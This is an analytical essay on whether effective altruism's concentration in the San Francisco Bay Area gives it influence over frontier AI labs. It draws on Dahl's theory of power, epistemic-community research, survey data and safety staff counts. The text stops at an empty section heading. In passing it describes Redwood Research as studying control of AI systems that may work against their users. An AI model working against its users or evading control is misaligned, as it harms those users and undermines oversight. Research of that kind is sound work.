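# Does effective altruism's presence in the San Francisco Bay Area give it leverage over AI safety?

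## What effective altruism is, and what leverage would mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how money and careers can do the most good. One of its main causes is reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many effective altruists, and many members of a related network, the rationalists, work on that risk from the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley, Oakland and Silicon Valley. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, also have their headquarters there. It is hard to show that this closeness gives the movement leverage over what the companies do.

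### The movement and its neighbours

The movement's intellectual roots go back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, according to an AFP article that The Standard carried in October 2026. In 1972, Singer started from the claim, which few people dispute, that anyone who can save a drowning child ought to do so even if it ruins their clothes. He argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to give up comforts to save lives abroad.

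That leaves open which gifts save the most lives. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good a charity does. Earlier evaluators had mostly looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income.

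Effective altruism turned to catastrophic risk later, with longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. If distance in space does not matter morally, distance in time arguably does not either, and a disaster that ended humanity would prevent every later generation from existing. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports EA, told AFP that the movement has three big causes today, global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and he called the last the most controversial. AI falls under catastrophic risk and gets the most attention at the moment, but Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in the Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health has received much more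 money than AI for many years.

The rationalist community grew up around the forum LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. It shares many members and ideas with EA, in particular a habit of arguing in probabilities. The two are still distinct, since a rationalist need not give to charity and an effective altruist may spend a career on malaria without ever thinking about AI.

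Effective altruists use "AI safety" to mean the attempt to keep advanced AI systems obedient to human instructions and values. Many of them believe that without it, AI has a good chance of destroying humanity. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that this belief, together with high hopes for what AI could do, drew many of them to jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These three are frontier laboratories, companies that train the most capable general models.

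### Who counts as "in"

EA has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. One attendee at EA's New York conference in October 2026 described the movement to AFP as "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". A 2024 survey found that members were mostly male, mostly left-leaning and 32 years old on average, but such surveys can only reach people who are willing to identify as effective altruists.

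Anthropic's relationship to EA is hard to classify. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says that he is not part of EA. But he was once Karnofsky's roommate, and Karnofsky has since married Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, and gone to work there. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organisation. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, contrasts these remarks with the speakers' ties to the movement. In a January 2026 essay, which NDTV reported on in *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which is what a committed effective altruist would do.

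The denials are weak evidence in either direction. Anyone in business has had a reason to avoid the label since Sam Bankman-Fried, once the public face of EA, went to prison for fraud. People also drift away from movements, or agree with much of a movement's thinking without ever joining.

Who counts as a member of the effective altruism community can settle the question of its influence before any decision is examined. In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei published a long essay arguing that the mounting risks of AI warranted a slowdown. If he is a member, then someone in the community was running a frontier laboratory and arguing for a slowdown from that position. Otherwise, the most one could claim is that friends and relatives in the community had helped to persuade him.

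A workable definition of the community is the people and organisations that work on AI risk and have ties to EA or the rationalists, whatever they call themselves. This excludes EA's malaria charities and the many AI safety researchers who have no such ties. Amodei is a borderline case, and a conclusion that depends on whether he is included deserves little confidence.

### Leverage as a difference between worlds

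In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. Nobody would say he had power over the drivers who obeyed, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over them.

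He measured A's power over B as the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, minus the probability that B acts that way if A does not. In his example, the Senate votes for higher taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for them on television and 0.1 if he does not, so the President's power over the vote through a television appeal is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, A's power is zero, however well A and B know each other.

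The same subtraction works for a community and for its address. The community effect is the difference in a decision between the world as it is and a world without the community:

P(decision | community in the Bay Area) − P(decision | no community)

The location effect holds the people and the money fixed, and changes only where they are:

P(decision | community in the Bay Area) − P(decision | same people and money elsewhere)

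In an invented example, a laboratory has a 0.6 probability of adopting some safety rule. That probability would be 0.5 if the community had settled elsewhere and 0.2 if it had never existed. The community effect is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the location effect is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The community would have three-quarters of the same influence on this rule if it were based in another city, so attributing all of that influence to the Bay Area would overstate the location effect by a factor of four.

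Neither figure measures the safety effect, which is whether the changed decision lowers the risk from AI, raises it or leaves it the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious accident is 5 per cent without the rule and 4 per cent with it. With a location effect of 0.1, the community's presence in the Bay Area lowers the chance by 0.1 × 1 percentage point, or a tenth of a point. But the rule might reassure people who ought to stay worried, and so raise the chance of an accident to 6 per cent. The same location effect would then add a tenth of a point to the risk. The multiplication also assumes that living nearby affects the risk only through this one decision. If the same neighbours help the laboratory to build stronger models sooner, the calculation has to include that effect too.

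The location effect raises some difficulties even in theory. Its size for a given decision depends on whether one compares the Bay Area with, for example, London, which has Google DeepMind, or Washington, which has Congress. The effect could also be negative. Dahl allowed for negative power, giving the example of a father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming, and noted that his measure of power does not depend on intent. Similarly, a community that lives among technology companies might put off a legislator whom it would have won over from Washington. Moving the community might also change who belongs to it, since some members joined because of people they met in Berkeley.

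The effects also can't be added into a single total. Dahl compared his power over ten students with the New Haven police's power over drivers who parked near his office. He could bring the students to a Friday exam, and the police could keep about half the drivers to the time limit. He thought it impossible to say who had more power, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people responding and the change in probability. A location effect of 0.1 on a company's testing policy and one of 0.1 on a state law are therefore separate findings.

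### Why access is not influence

Much of the proof people cite for the community's power consists of shared addresses, friendships, marriages and former jobs. In Dahl's terms, these establish a connection between A, the party that may hold power, and B, the party it may influence. Dahl considered a connection necessary for power because he held that there is no action at a distance. These ties may also form part of A's base, his term for the resources A could use. But a base has no effect until somebody uses it, and a connection only means that influence was possible.

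Ties of this kind are especially poor evidence of leverage because people who already fear AI tend to seek each other out. Two friends who agree on a safety rule may have agreed before they met. Influence can also run from a laboratory to its critics, since an employee who spends every weekend with them may leave them less critical.

Showing that a group influenced a decision requires evidence about the decision itself. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on how experts shape international policy, Haas (1992) calls the method straightforward but painstaking. The researcher works out who belongs to the group and what they believe, traces what they did and when, identifies plausible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and tests rival explanations.

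The most direct evidence is drafts, minutes or messages that record what a company meant to do before it received the community's advice and what it did afterwards. A public acknowledgement is much weaker evidence because, as Haas notes, decision makers sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can point to the experts' advice if it goes wrong. He adds that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes get the policy they want anyway.

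The order of events can at least rule out some claims of influence. Dahl describes a corporation whose president is obeyed at once whenever he announces a new policy. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand. If a laboratory had settled on a rule before anyone in the community proposed it, the community did not cause it. Even if the community proposed the rule first, it may not have caused it, because both may have been reacting to the same event.

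Comparisons provide the most useful evidence of whether location matters. Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations where a group was active with those where it was not, and looking at policy before, during and after its activity. Isolating the effect of location would require comparing laboratories in different cities with similar ties to the EA community. If a London laboratory with many EA-linked staff adopts the same rules as its Californian rivals at about the same time, the ties may matter but the location probably does not. These comparisons will be rough because there are few frontier laboratories and they copy each other.

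Decisions that went against the decider's interest are also informative because they rule out self-interest, the most obvious rival explanation. In a case on the ozone layer in Haas's collection, atmospheric scientists employed by a company held to their findings even though these ran counter to the company's immediate economic needs. A laboratory that gives up revenue to follow a safety rule offers comparable evidence, though it is seldom clear-cut, since caution can also please customers and regulators. Such a decision also shows only that somebody had a conviction, not where it came from.

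### When expert networks sway policy

Haas calls a group of this sort an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge and a policy project. The people who work on AI risk from within EA and rationalism fit most of this description. They want to prevent human extinction, believe that badly controlled AI could cause it, use probabilities to weigh evidence, and have a policy programme.

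The effective altruism community fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community less well on expertise. Haas requires members to share a knowledge base they agree on, and he classes groups with common interests but a disputed knowledge base with interest groups and social movements. The danger of extinction from AI is heavily disputed. The community therefore looks like an epistemic community when it advises on how to test a model for a specific hazard, and more like a social movement when it argues that development should slow down. Its advice would probably have more influence in the first role.

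Haas's theory also explains why officials listen to epistemic communities. Officials who face a complex problem often cannot tell where their own interests lie, and a crisis may push them to ask people who claim to know. But the theory is about influence, and Haas explicitly sets aside whether the advice is correct. An epistemic community produces agreement among its members, but what they agree on may be false. The theory therefore contained the gap between the community effect and the safety effect long before anyone applied it to AI.

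Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed the studies that followed. Critics had complained that researchers assumed experts had access to decision makers and overlooked competitors who might be more convincing, and that the experts might be serving their own careers. Cross accepts that context matters, and proposes using case studies, interviews and close tracing of how decisions were made to isolate what the experts contributed. She hypothesises that internal cohesion, built through socialising and personal relationships, makes a network more persuasive to outsiders.

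Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, condensed her review into five conditions and applied them to AI. Experts do better when:

- the issue is uncertain and politically salient;
- they have access to decision makers and understand them;
- there are respected data, and their goals suit existing institutions;
- they act at an early or technical stage;
- their coalition is credible and more cohesive than its rivals.

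He judged that all five broadly favoured AI experts between 2013 and 2019, and he added bargaining power, because companies were competing for a small pool of skilled staff. His main example is the employee protest against Project Maven, Google's contract with the US military. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract.

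None of this can simply be credited to EA. Belfield's "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and other technology workers, most of whom have no link to EA, and the Maven protest was about weapons work. Belfield also expected the terms of debate to become more fixed and the subject more political, which would reduce experts' opportunity for influence without ending it. By September 2026, senior Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

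Some of Belfield's conditions may depend on where the experts live, though he did not ask which. Uncertainty about AI and the data are the same in Boston as in Berkeley. Access to the people who run laboratories plausibly does depend on location, and so does cohesion, if Cross is right that it grows out of personal relationships. An early say in a company's plans might too, when those plans first come up in conversation. If the Bay Area gives the community an advantage, it most likely comes through these last three conditions.

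## How the community came to the Bay Area, and how concentrated it is

The community began to settle in the Bay Area about ten years before OpenAI was founded. In February 2005 Yudkowsky moved there with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). GiveWell came in 2013, and after 2016 more and more groups working on AI risk opened in Berkeley.

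Effective altruist groups' reasons for coming to the Bay Area help show how much of their closeness to AI companies was luck. Groups that came for donors could have ended up in a city with no frontier laboratory, while those that wanted to be near the companies would have followed them to any city.

### Towards donors

The Singularity Institute told its supporters that being in Silicon Valley should help it "stay in better contact with donors" and find staff and collaborators, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* (2020).

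GiveWell had similar reasons, although it worked mostly on global health at the time. It wanted to work more closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that GiveWell had met the couple the year before, and that the couple aimed to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes. Good Ventures gave $2 million to GiveWell's top-rated charities in 2012. By February 2013, the two organisations were sharing an office in San Francisco (GiveWell, 2013).

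GiveWell's staff also had a hunch about donors in general. According to GiveWell's *Self-evaluation* (2013), they thought that rich New Yorkers often sat on several boards and had largely chosen their causes, while more of Silicon Valley's rich might still be undecided. The Californians also seemed to know more of each other, and were perhaps more sympathetic to GiveWell's values. The staff acknowledged arguments on both sides, but moved because they already knew their East Coast network well and expected to lose little by leaving it, whereas in California they might find major donors they could never have met from New York.

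GiveWell Labs, a GiveWell side project that looked into causes beyond global health, grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety and has been called Coefficient Giving since 2025. Much of the money for AI safety is in San Francisco because GiveWell moved there to raise funds for other charities. GiveWell did not mention any effect on AI among its reasons for the move.

Organisations don't always give their real reasons, but the dates support the stated ones. In 2013, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build general AI, was in London.

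### Towards each other

The later arrivals are harder to explain. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced in May 2016 that it would move from England to the Bay Area, and it had visas for the whole team by April 2017. In its annual review for 2018, it listed moving to London among its priorities, and it left in 2019. By then it was steering many of its readers towards AI safety and hoped to become a major source of candidates for the safety and policy teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, so it evidently did not think it had to be near OpenAI to do this.

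The Effective Altruism Foundation, which studied conflicts involving advanced AI, also moved to London in 2019 to attract and keep staff more easily and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. So California was not the only place where an organisation moved to be near colleagues.

The rationalists had their own institutions in Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, drew people to the area. In 2017 CFAR reported that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. This finding is hard to interpret because people who will move for a cause probably differ from those who attend a workshop and go home. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic centre, opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart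 Russell, had taught at the university since the 1980s, which is enough to explain the centre's location without any pull from the community.

Most of the groups that now work on AI safety in Berkeley are younger than that. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 2021 as the founding year of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. It gives the same year for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and for Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran in downtown Berkeley. By 2022, staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and other groups had desks there. METR, which tests what AI models can do, was founded in 2023.

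By 2021 both OpenAI and Anthropic were across the bay in San Francisco, so these newer groups could have come to be near the companies. METR in particular needs the companies' cooperation to test their models before release. But by then Berkeley also had the researchers and San Francisco had the main funder, so we can't tell from the dates which of these attracted the groups. In *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that EA would absorb less of Silicon Valley's culture if it were less centred there. Another replied that new projects on the East Coast would lose the benefits of being near the densest concentrations of other organisations, "especially funders".

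### The debate about leaving

In 2020 the pandemic gave the rationalists a chance to leave. *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020) reports that its author had always dismissed the idea, because several hundred people with jobs, leases and friends in Berkeley would have had to agree on another city and move together. The pandemic had since made work remote, and most of the shared houses the author knew had moved or dissolved. Readers complained about rents, wildfires and crime, and the suggested destinations ranged from Oxford to a private island. MIRI was seriously considering Canada and the north-eastern United States.

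The same author, who worked at MIRI, summed up the replies in *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) and recommended staying. The post contains one of the few estimates of how many rationalists lived in the area. The author counted about 30 group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, and assumed that each housed five people and that half the community lived in such houses. That gives 38 × 5 × 2 = 380 people, which the author rounded up to "at least 400" because other evidence, such as ticket sales for a winter celebration, suggested an undercount.

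The case for staying in the Bay Area was mostly about living near other rationalists. People who live close together exchange ideas face to face, change jobs without moving house, and meet future co-founders at parties. The author and a colleague had each worked at four rationalist or EA organisations, and thought only a large local community made this possible. When the author's household tried to guess who among everyone they knew would follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire, they could name five people. The case also included the tech industry as a source of recruits and of well-paid jobs for anyone who wanted to leave a charity, but it did not include access to the people who ran AI companies.

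The author disliked the place and, given a magic wand, would probably have moved everybody to Oxford, which makes the recommendation more credible. Still, this account of what held the community together is one MIRI employee's view, and some readers of *Location Discussion Takeaways* disputed it. One thought that even if MIRI had always been in Oxford, there would still have been rationalist communities in the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle, though perhaps without the sense of one main hub. Another pointed out that concentration helps people get work done but hurts recruitment, which would go better with a healthy community near every major university.

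MIRI eventually decided to stay in Berkeley. In an update to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (Bensinger, 2021), it explained that it had become less certain of its overall strategy and did not want to take on the large cost of moving based on a guess about what that strategy would be in two or five years. It also planned to put less emphasis on staff working from its office. Neither reason is an endorsement of Berkeley. Once a few hundred people live in one place, they may stay because leaving is expensive, whether or not the place still suits them.

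Money could still get people to move quickly. In early 2022 many effective altruists were living temporarily in the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried, who had suddenly become another very rich donor to the movement, had based his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* (2022) cites this as a sign that many members would relocate if the outcome justified it. FTX collapsed that November.

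The hub therefore started more because of donors than because of AI companies, and it lasted because members had colleagues there. The companies may well have attracted some of the groups that opened after 2020, but there is little direct evidence of this. The community is near OpenAI and Anthropic partly by accident, but it can have as much influence as if it had chosen the area to be close to them.

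### Where effective altruists live

Only a small minority of effective altruists live in Berkeley. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a survey that asks effective altruists around the world where they live. The Bay Area had more respondents than any other city or region in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* and *EA Survey 2020*, but London was ahead by the time of Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*.

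| Share of all respondents | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 9% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| London | 7% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| New York | 4% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| United States as a whole | 36% | 39% | 34.4% |

The survey reaches whoever sees it and chooses to answer, because there is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. In 2018 its distributors included 80,000 Hours, EA London and Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, and each has readers in different places. An energetic local organiser can raise a city's share of respondents even if no new members move there. Elsey and Moss therefore warn against reading changes between years as the growth or decline of a hub.

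Missing answers add more noise, since about a quarter of respondents in 2019 did not name a city. The Bay Area's share that year was 6.5 per cent with them included and 8.8 per cent without them. London's lead of one percentage point in 2024 is well below that difference, so it is weak evidence that London has more effective altruists.

The survey may also miss people in the Bay Area more often than elsewhere. Elsey and Moss found that respondents there were especially unlikely to belong to a local EA group, which is one of the ways people hear about the survey. It can also miss people who avoid the EA label, including some rationalists and some people at AI companies. None of these problems is likely to be large enough that the true figure is 50 per cent rather than 6.

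A small share can still be a high concentration, because the Bay Area has few people. Geographers measure this with a location quotient, which divides a place's share of some group by its share of the general population. A quotient of 1 means that the group is as common there as anywhere else. The Bay Area had 5.7 per cent of all respondents in 2024 and the United States had 34.4 per cent, so the region had 5.7 ÷ 34.4, or 16.6 per cent, of the American ones. In the 2020 census its nine counties had 7.77 million of the country's 331.4 million people, or 2.34 per cent. The quotient is then:

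16.6% ÷ 2.34% ≈ 7.1

Effective altruists were thus about seven times as common in the Bay Area as in the country as a whole. This ratio depends on where the Bay Area's boundary is drawn, which the survey left to its respondents. If they meant only the metropolitan area around San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley, which has 4.75 million people, the ratio would be nearly 12. A fairer comparison might use graduates or software engineers instead of the whole population, since EA recruits heavily from both groups. That would lower the ratio, because the Bay Area has so many of them.

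The same calculation for Washington, which had 3.8 per cent of all respondents, gives a quotient of nearly 6, using its metropolitan population of 6.4 million. London's quotient is just under 4, as it has half of Britain's respondents and about 13 per cent of its people. So EA is unusually concentrated in the Bay Area, but also in other places with many EA jobs.

The same calculation for earlier years shows that the decline had two parts. The Bay Area's share of American respondents fell from about 25 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2020, for reasons that are unclear. Between 2020 and 2024 that share hardly changed, but the Bay Area fell from 6.3 to 5.7 per cent of all respondents because the United States made up a smaller share of the total.

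Committed members are somewhat more concentrated. In 2019, 414 respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, and 62 of them (15 per cent) lived in the Bay Area, more than in any other city. However, the survey gave working at an EA organisation as an example of high engagement, so cities with many such organisations were bound to rank high. In 2024, 72 per cent of Oxford's respondents, 51 per cent of Washington's and 49 per cent of London's put themselves in the top category.

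### Where the safety staff work

Where people who work on AI safety are based matters more for influence over laboratories. McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research, meaning research on AI systems themselves rather than policy, and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on it. The ten largest have 287, almost half of the roughly 600 he counted as active in 2025. He gave no addresses, so the last column of the table roughly classifies organisations by the location of their head office.

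| Organisation | Technical safety staff | Head office |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | London |
| Anthropic | 40 | Bay Area |
| METR | 31 | Bay Area |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | London |
| Apart Research | 30 | None (remote) |
| Goodfire | 29 | Bay Area |
| MATS | 20 | Bay Area |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | Bay Area |
| Apollo Research | 19 | London |
| Constellation | 18 | Bay Area |

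On this count the Bay Area has 158 of the 287, or 55 per cent, and London has 99, or 34 per cent. No other city has any. Without the two laboratories, Anthropic and DeepMind, the Bay Area's share is almost the same, at 118 of 217, or 54 per cent.

The numbers are rough, and readers of the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected to several of them. McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at CHAI replied that this measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, rather than how many work on AI safety. Academics who do such work without using the label are missing. He put CHAI's technical staff at about 18 rather than McAleese's 10, which would tie it with Constellation for tenth place. He also noted that many Chinese groups were absent. Counting more staff at CHAI would raise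 the Bay Area's share, while adding Chinese groups would lower it.

Coding organisations by head office also introduces errors, because Anthropic has staff in London, DeepMind has staff in California, and MATS has trained researchers in both places. The table also includes organisations outside the community. Its largest employer is part of the British government, and the Stanford centre is a university group. The table supports the claim that technical AI safety has two main cities, but it doesn't show what fraction of effective altruists in the field live in either.

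By contrast, the four largest entries on McAleese's separate list of policy, governance and advocacy groups are all in Europe. The European AI Office in Brussels has 50 staff, and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain has 40. Two other British bodies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the policy side of the AI Security Institute, have 25 each. Together the four have 140 of the 489 people on the list, though someone at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 belonged there. No Bay Area group on the list comes close to the largest of these. Open Philanthropy has 15 people on it and OpenAI has 10.

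### Who publishes safety research

Staff lists start from organisations already known for AI safety, whereas a project published in 2026 started from research papers. It used an AI model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

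The study then searched the full text of the safety papers, in the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements, for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A model checked each match to exclude passing mentions. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a listed group. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be obtained had one, or 16 per cent.

Nine papers are far too few for a reliable starting point. But the figure for 2026 is also low compared with the larger sample of all years, in which about 600 of some 2,300 papers, roughly 26 per cent, had such a link. The organisations on the list published far more than before, but everyone else's output grew faster.

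This probably understates the community's part in the field. The authors estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. They also excluded workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. For example, they found only nine papers on AI control, which Redwood specialises in. But the list includes Google DeepMind and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, so a link to an organisation on it doesn't necessarily mean a link to EA, let alone to Berkeley. The project did not record where the papers' authors live.

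Even with these reservations, most of the people who now publish on AI safety at the main conferences seem to have no formal tie to the organisations that started the field. The community can't reach most of these researchers by talking to its neighbours in Berkeley.

The Bay Area community therefore consists of a few hundred people, many of them in technical safety groups, along with their largest funder. Most of the wider EA movement lives elsewhere, and the biggest policy groups are in Europe. If location does give the community leverage, it should be easier to find in Californian laboratories' hiring and model testing than in laws.

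## How physical closeness affects hiring, trust and judgement

Living near a laboratory could give the community influence over it, starting when safety researchers meet its staff at a shared office, a house party or a conference. Each side learns who on the other is competent, and the researchers get some idea of what the laboratory is working on. The laboratory might then hire a few of the researchers, or one of them might get to argue a point to someone who decides how it tests or releases a model. There is fairly good evidence that closeness helps people meet and get hired, but much less that it changes what a laboratory decides.

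### Where people meet

Constellation, the shared office in downtown Berkeley, is now an independent charity. According to its job advertisement *Program Coordinator (UX)*, over 200 people a week use the office, from dozens of AI safety organisations in industry, government, universities and the charity sector. Hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits each year. These are the charity's own figures, and they can't show how often safety researchers there meet people with a say in a laboratory's decisions.

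Constellation works with at least two frontier laboratories. Its staff support the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, as well as their own program, which pays people $8,400 a month to spend five months in Berkeley, according to the listing *Astra Fellowship*. They also run a Senior Briefings Program, which brings in senior decision-makers to learn about the risks of AI.

In a testimonial on Constellation's *Programs* page, Alex Mallen says that without its visiting fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved to the Bay Area or got his job at Redwood Research, at least not within the following year. Few people say so plainly what would have happened otherwise. But Constellation chose which testimonials to publish. Redwood is also a safety group, so his case shows a way into the safety community rather than into an AI lab.

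Lighthaven, also in downtown Berkeley, is a campus of about 30,000 square feet that Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind LessWrong, has run since 2023. Outside organisers put on almost all the events. These have included MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, and Manifest, a conference on prediction markets (Philippon 2025, *Lighthaven*). Lightcone's own festival for bloggers drew over 600 people in 2025. The campus cost about $3.6 million to run that year, of which customers covered $3.2 million.

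Lightcone's fundraising appeal for 2026 includes a guess that about 1 per cent of the 1,000 most important conversations in the Bay Area in the previous year, or ten conversations, took place at Lighthaven events. The guess comes from someone who was asking for donations, and nobody has identified a laboratory decision that came out of one of those conversations.

The same appeal claims, more boldly, that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. If this is true, the community has had a large effect, but mostly not because of its location, since people can read a forum anywhere. The appeal quotes Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, who visited the Beijing Academy of AI before an international summit on AI. He found that people in China sorted the risks of AI much as a LessWrong post would, though he did not know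 how much of this was due to the forum.

Writing has also replaced some of what newcomers once had to learn in person. According to Lightcone, in 2017 it was nearly impossible to understand research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) from public material alone, and most of the knowledge passed through conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, Lightcone says, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts on LessWrong were enough to understand it.

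In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising, and asked what had mattered most to their careers. About 125 listed the careers charity 80,000 Hours in their top four, 90 listed university groups and 70 listed EA conferences. Only about 15 listed Lightcone's work other than LessWrong. Lighthaven was too new to have influenced many careers, and Open Philanthropy picked the respondents itself. Still, the answers suggest that people usually enter the field through something available far from California. If so, the Bay Area would matter later, when they look for colleagues and jobs.

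### Research on distance

Researchers who share an office may do so because they already wanted to collaborate, which makes the effect of closeness hard to measure. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying laboratory moves at the Jussieu campus in Paris, which spent 17 years removing asbestos from its buildings. When a laboratory's turn came, the university moved it to whatever space was free, so laboratories had little say in which neighbours they gained or lost.

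Sharing a building made two laboratories about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Catalini argues that distance makes suitable partners harder to find, which affects who works with whom, and makes working together harder, which affects how good the results are. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, sees Catalini's Paris study as part of a wider pattern in which closeness matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going.

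The Paris finding applies well to safety researchers and laboratory staff who might write a paper together, but poorly to persuading a company to be safer. A Paris laboratory that met a promising partner had every reason to collaborate, whereas a safety rule may cost a company money or slow its work, and meeting the rule's advocates at lunch does not change that.

The best-known estimate of what clusters do for productivity comes from Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. He followed 109,846 American inventors over time and found that those who moved to a city with many others in their field went on to produce more and better patents. In the 2019 version of the study, a cluster 10 per cent larger raised a top inventor's output by 0.66 per cent, as Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reported. That is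 an elasticity of about 0.066. Doubling the size of a cluster therefore multiplies each inventor's output by

2^0.066 ≈ 1.047

which is a gain of just under 5 per cent. The effect adds up over a whole country. Moretti calculated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would cut the number of American patents by about 11 per cent.

If safety research works like invention, its researchers get slightly more done in Berkeley than they would if they were scattered. But engineers who make models more capable also gain from clustering, and safety researchers are part of their cluster, so their presence speeds up AI development too, though probably by a tiny amount. If, for illustration, the community made up 1 per cent of the researchers around San Francisco, its departure would lower everyone else's output by about 0.07 per cent. Any serious acceleration would have to come from what members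 do, such as founding companies.

Whether people at neighbouring companies talk to each other matters as much as how close they are. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Both were leading centres of electronics in the 1970s and ran into trouble in the 1980s, but Silicon Valley recovered much better. From interviews and company histories, she concluded that Californian engineers changed jobs freely and discussed their work with people at other companies, while the Boston companies kept their knowledge and people to themselves. A comparison of two regions can't give an effect size, and the regions differed in other ways that might explain the result.

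If Saxenian is right, closeness alone does little, since Boston's companies were also close together. Frontier laboratories are secretive about their unreleased models and training methods. They may therefore resemble the Boston companies she studied more than the Californian ones on the matters safety researchers would most like to hear about.

California also makes it easy to change jobs. Under a rule dating from 1872, its courts refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival after they leave. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the law plays a part. But workers in other Californian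 industries did not change employers more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

A safety researcher who loses faith in one laboratory can therefore move to another in San Francisco, which gives safety staff some bargaining power with their employers. By contrast, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year. But engineers in California who build more powerful models can move just as freely, and they take their know-how with them. The rule also protects anyone who works in California, so OpenAI's staff would be just as free to leave if every effective altruist outside the company lived in Boston.

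### From a fellowship to a job

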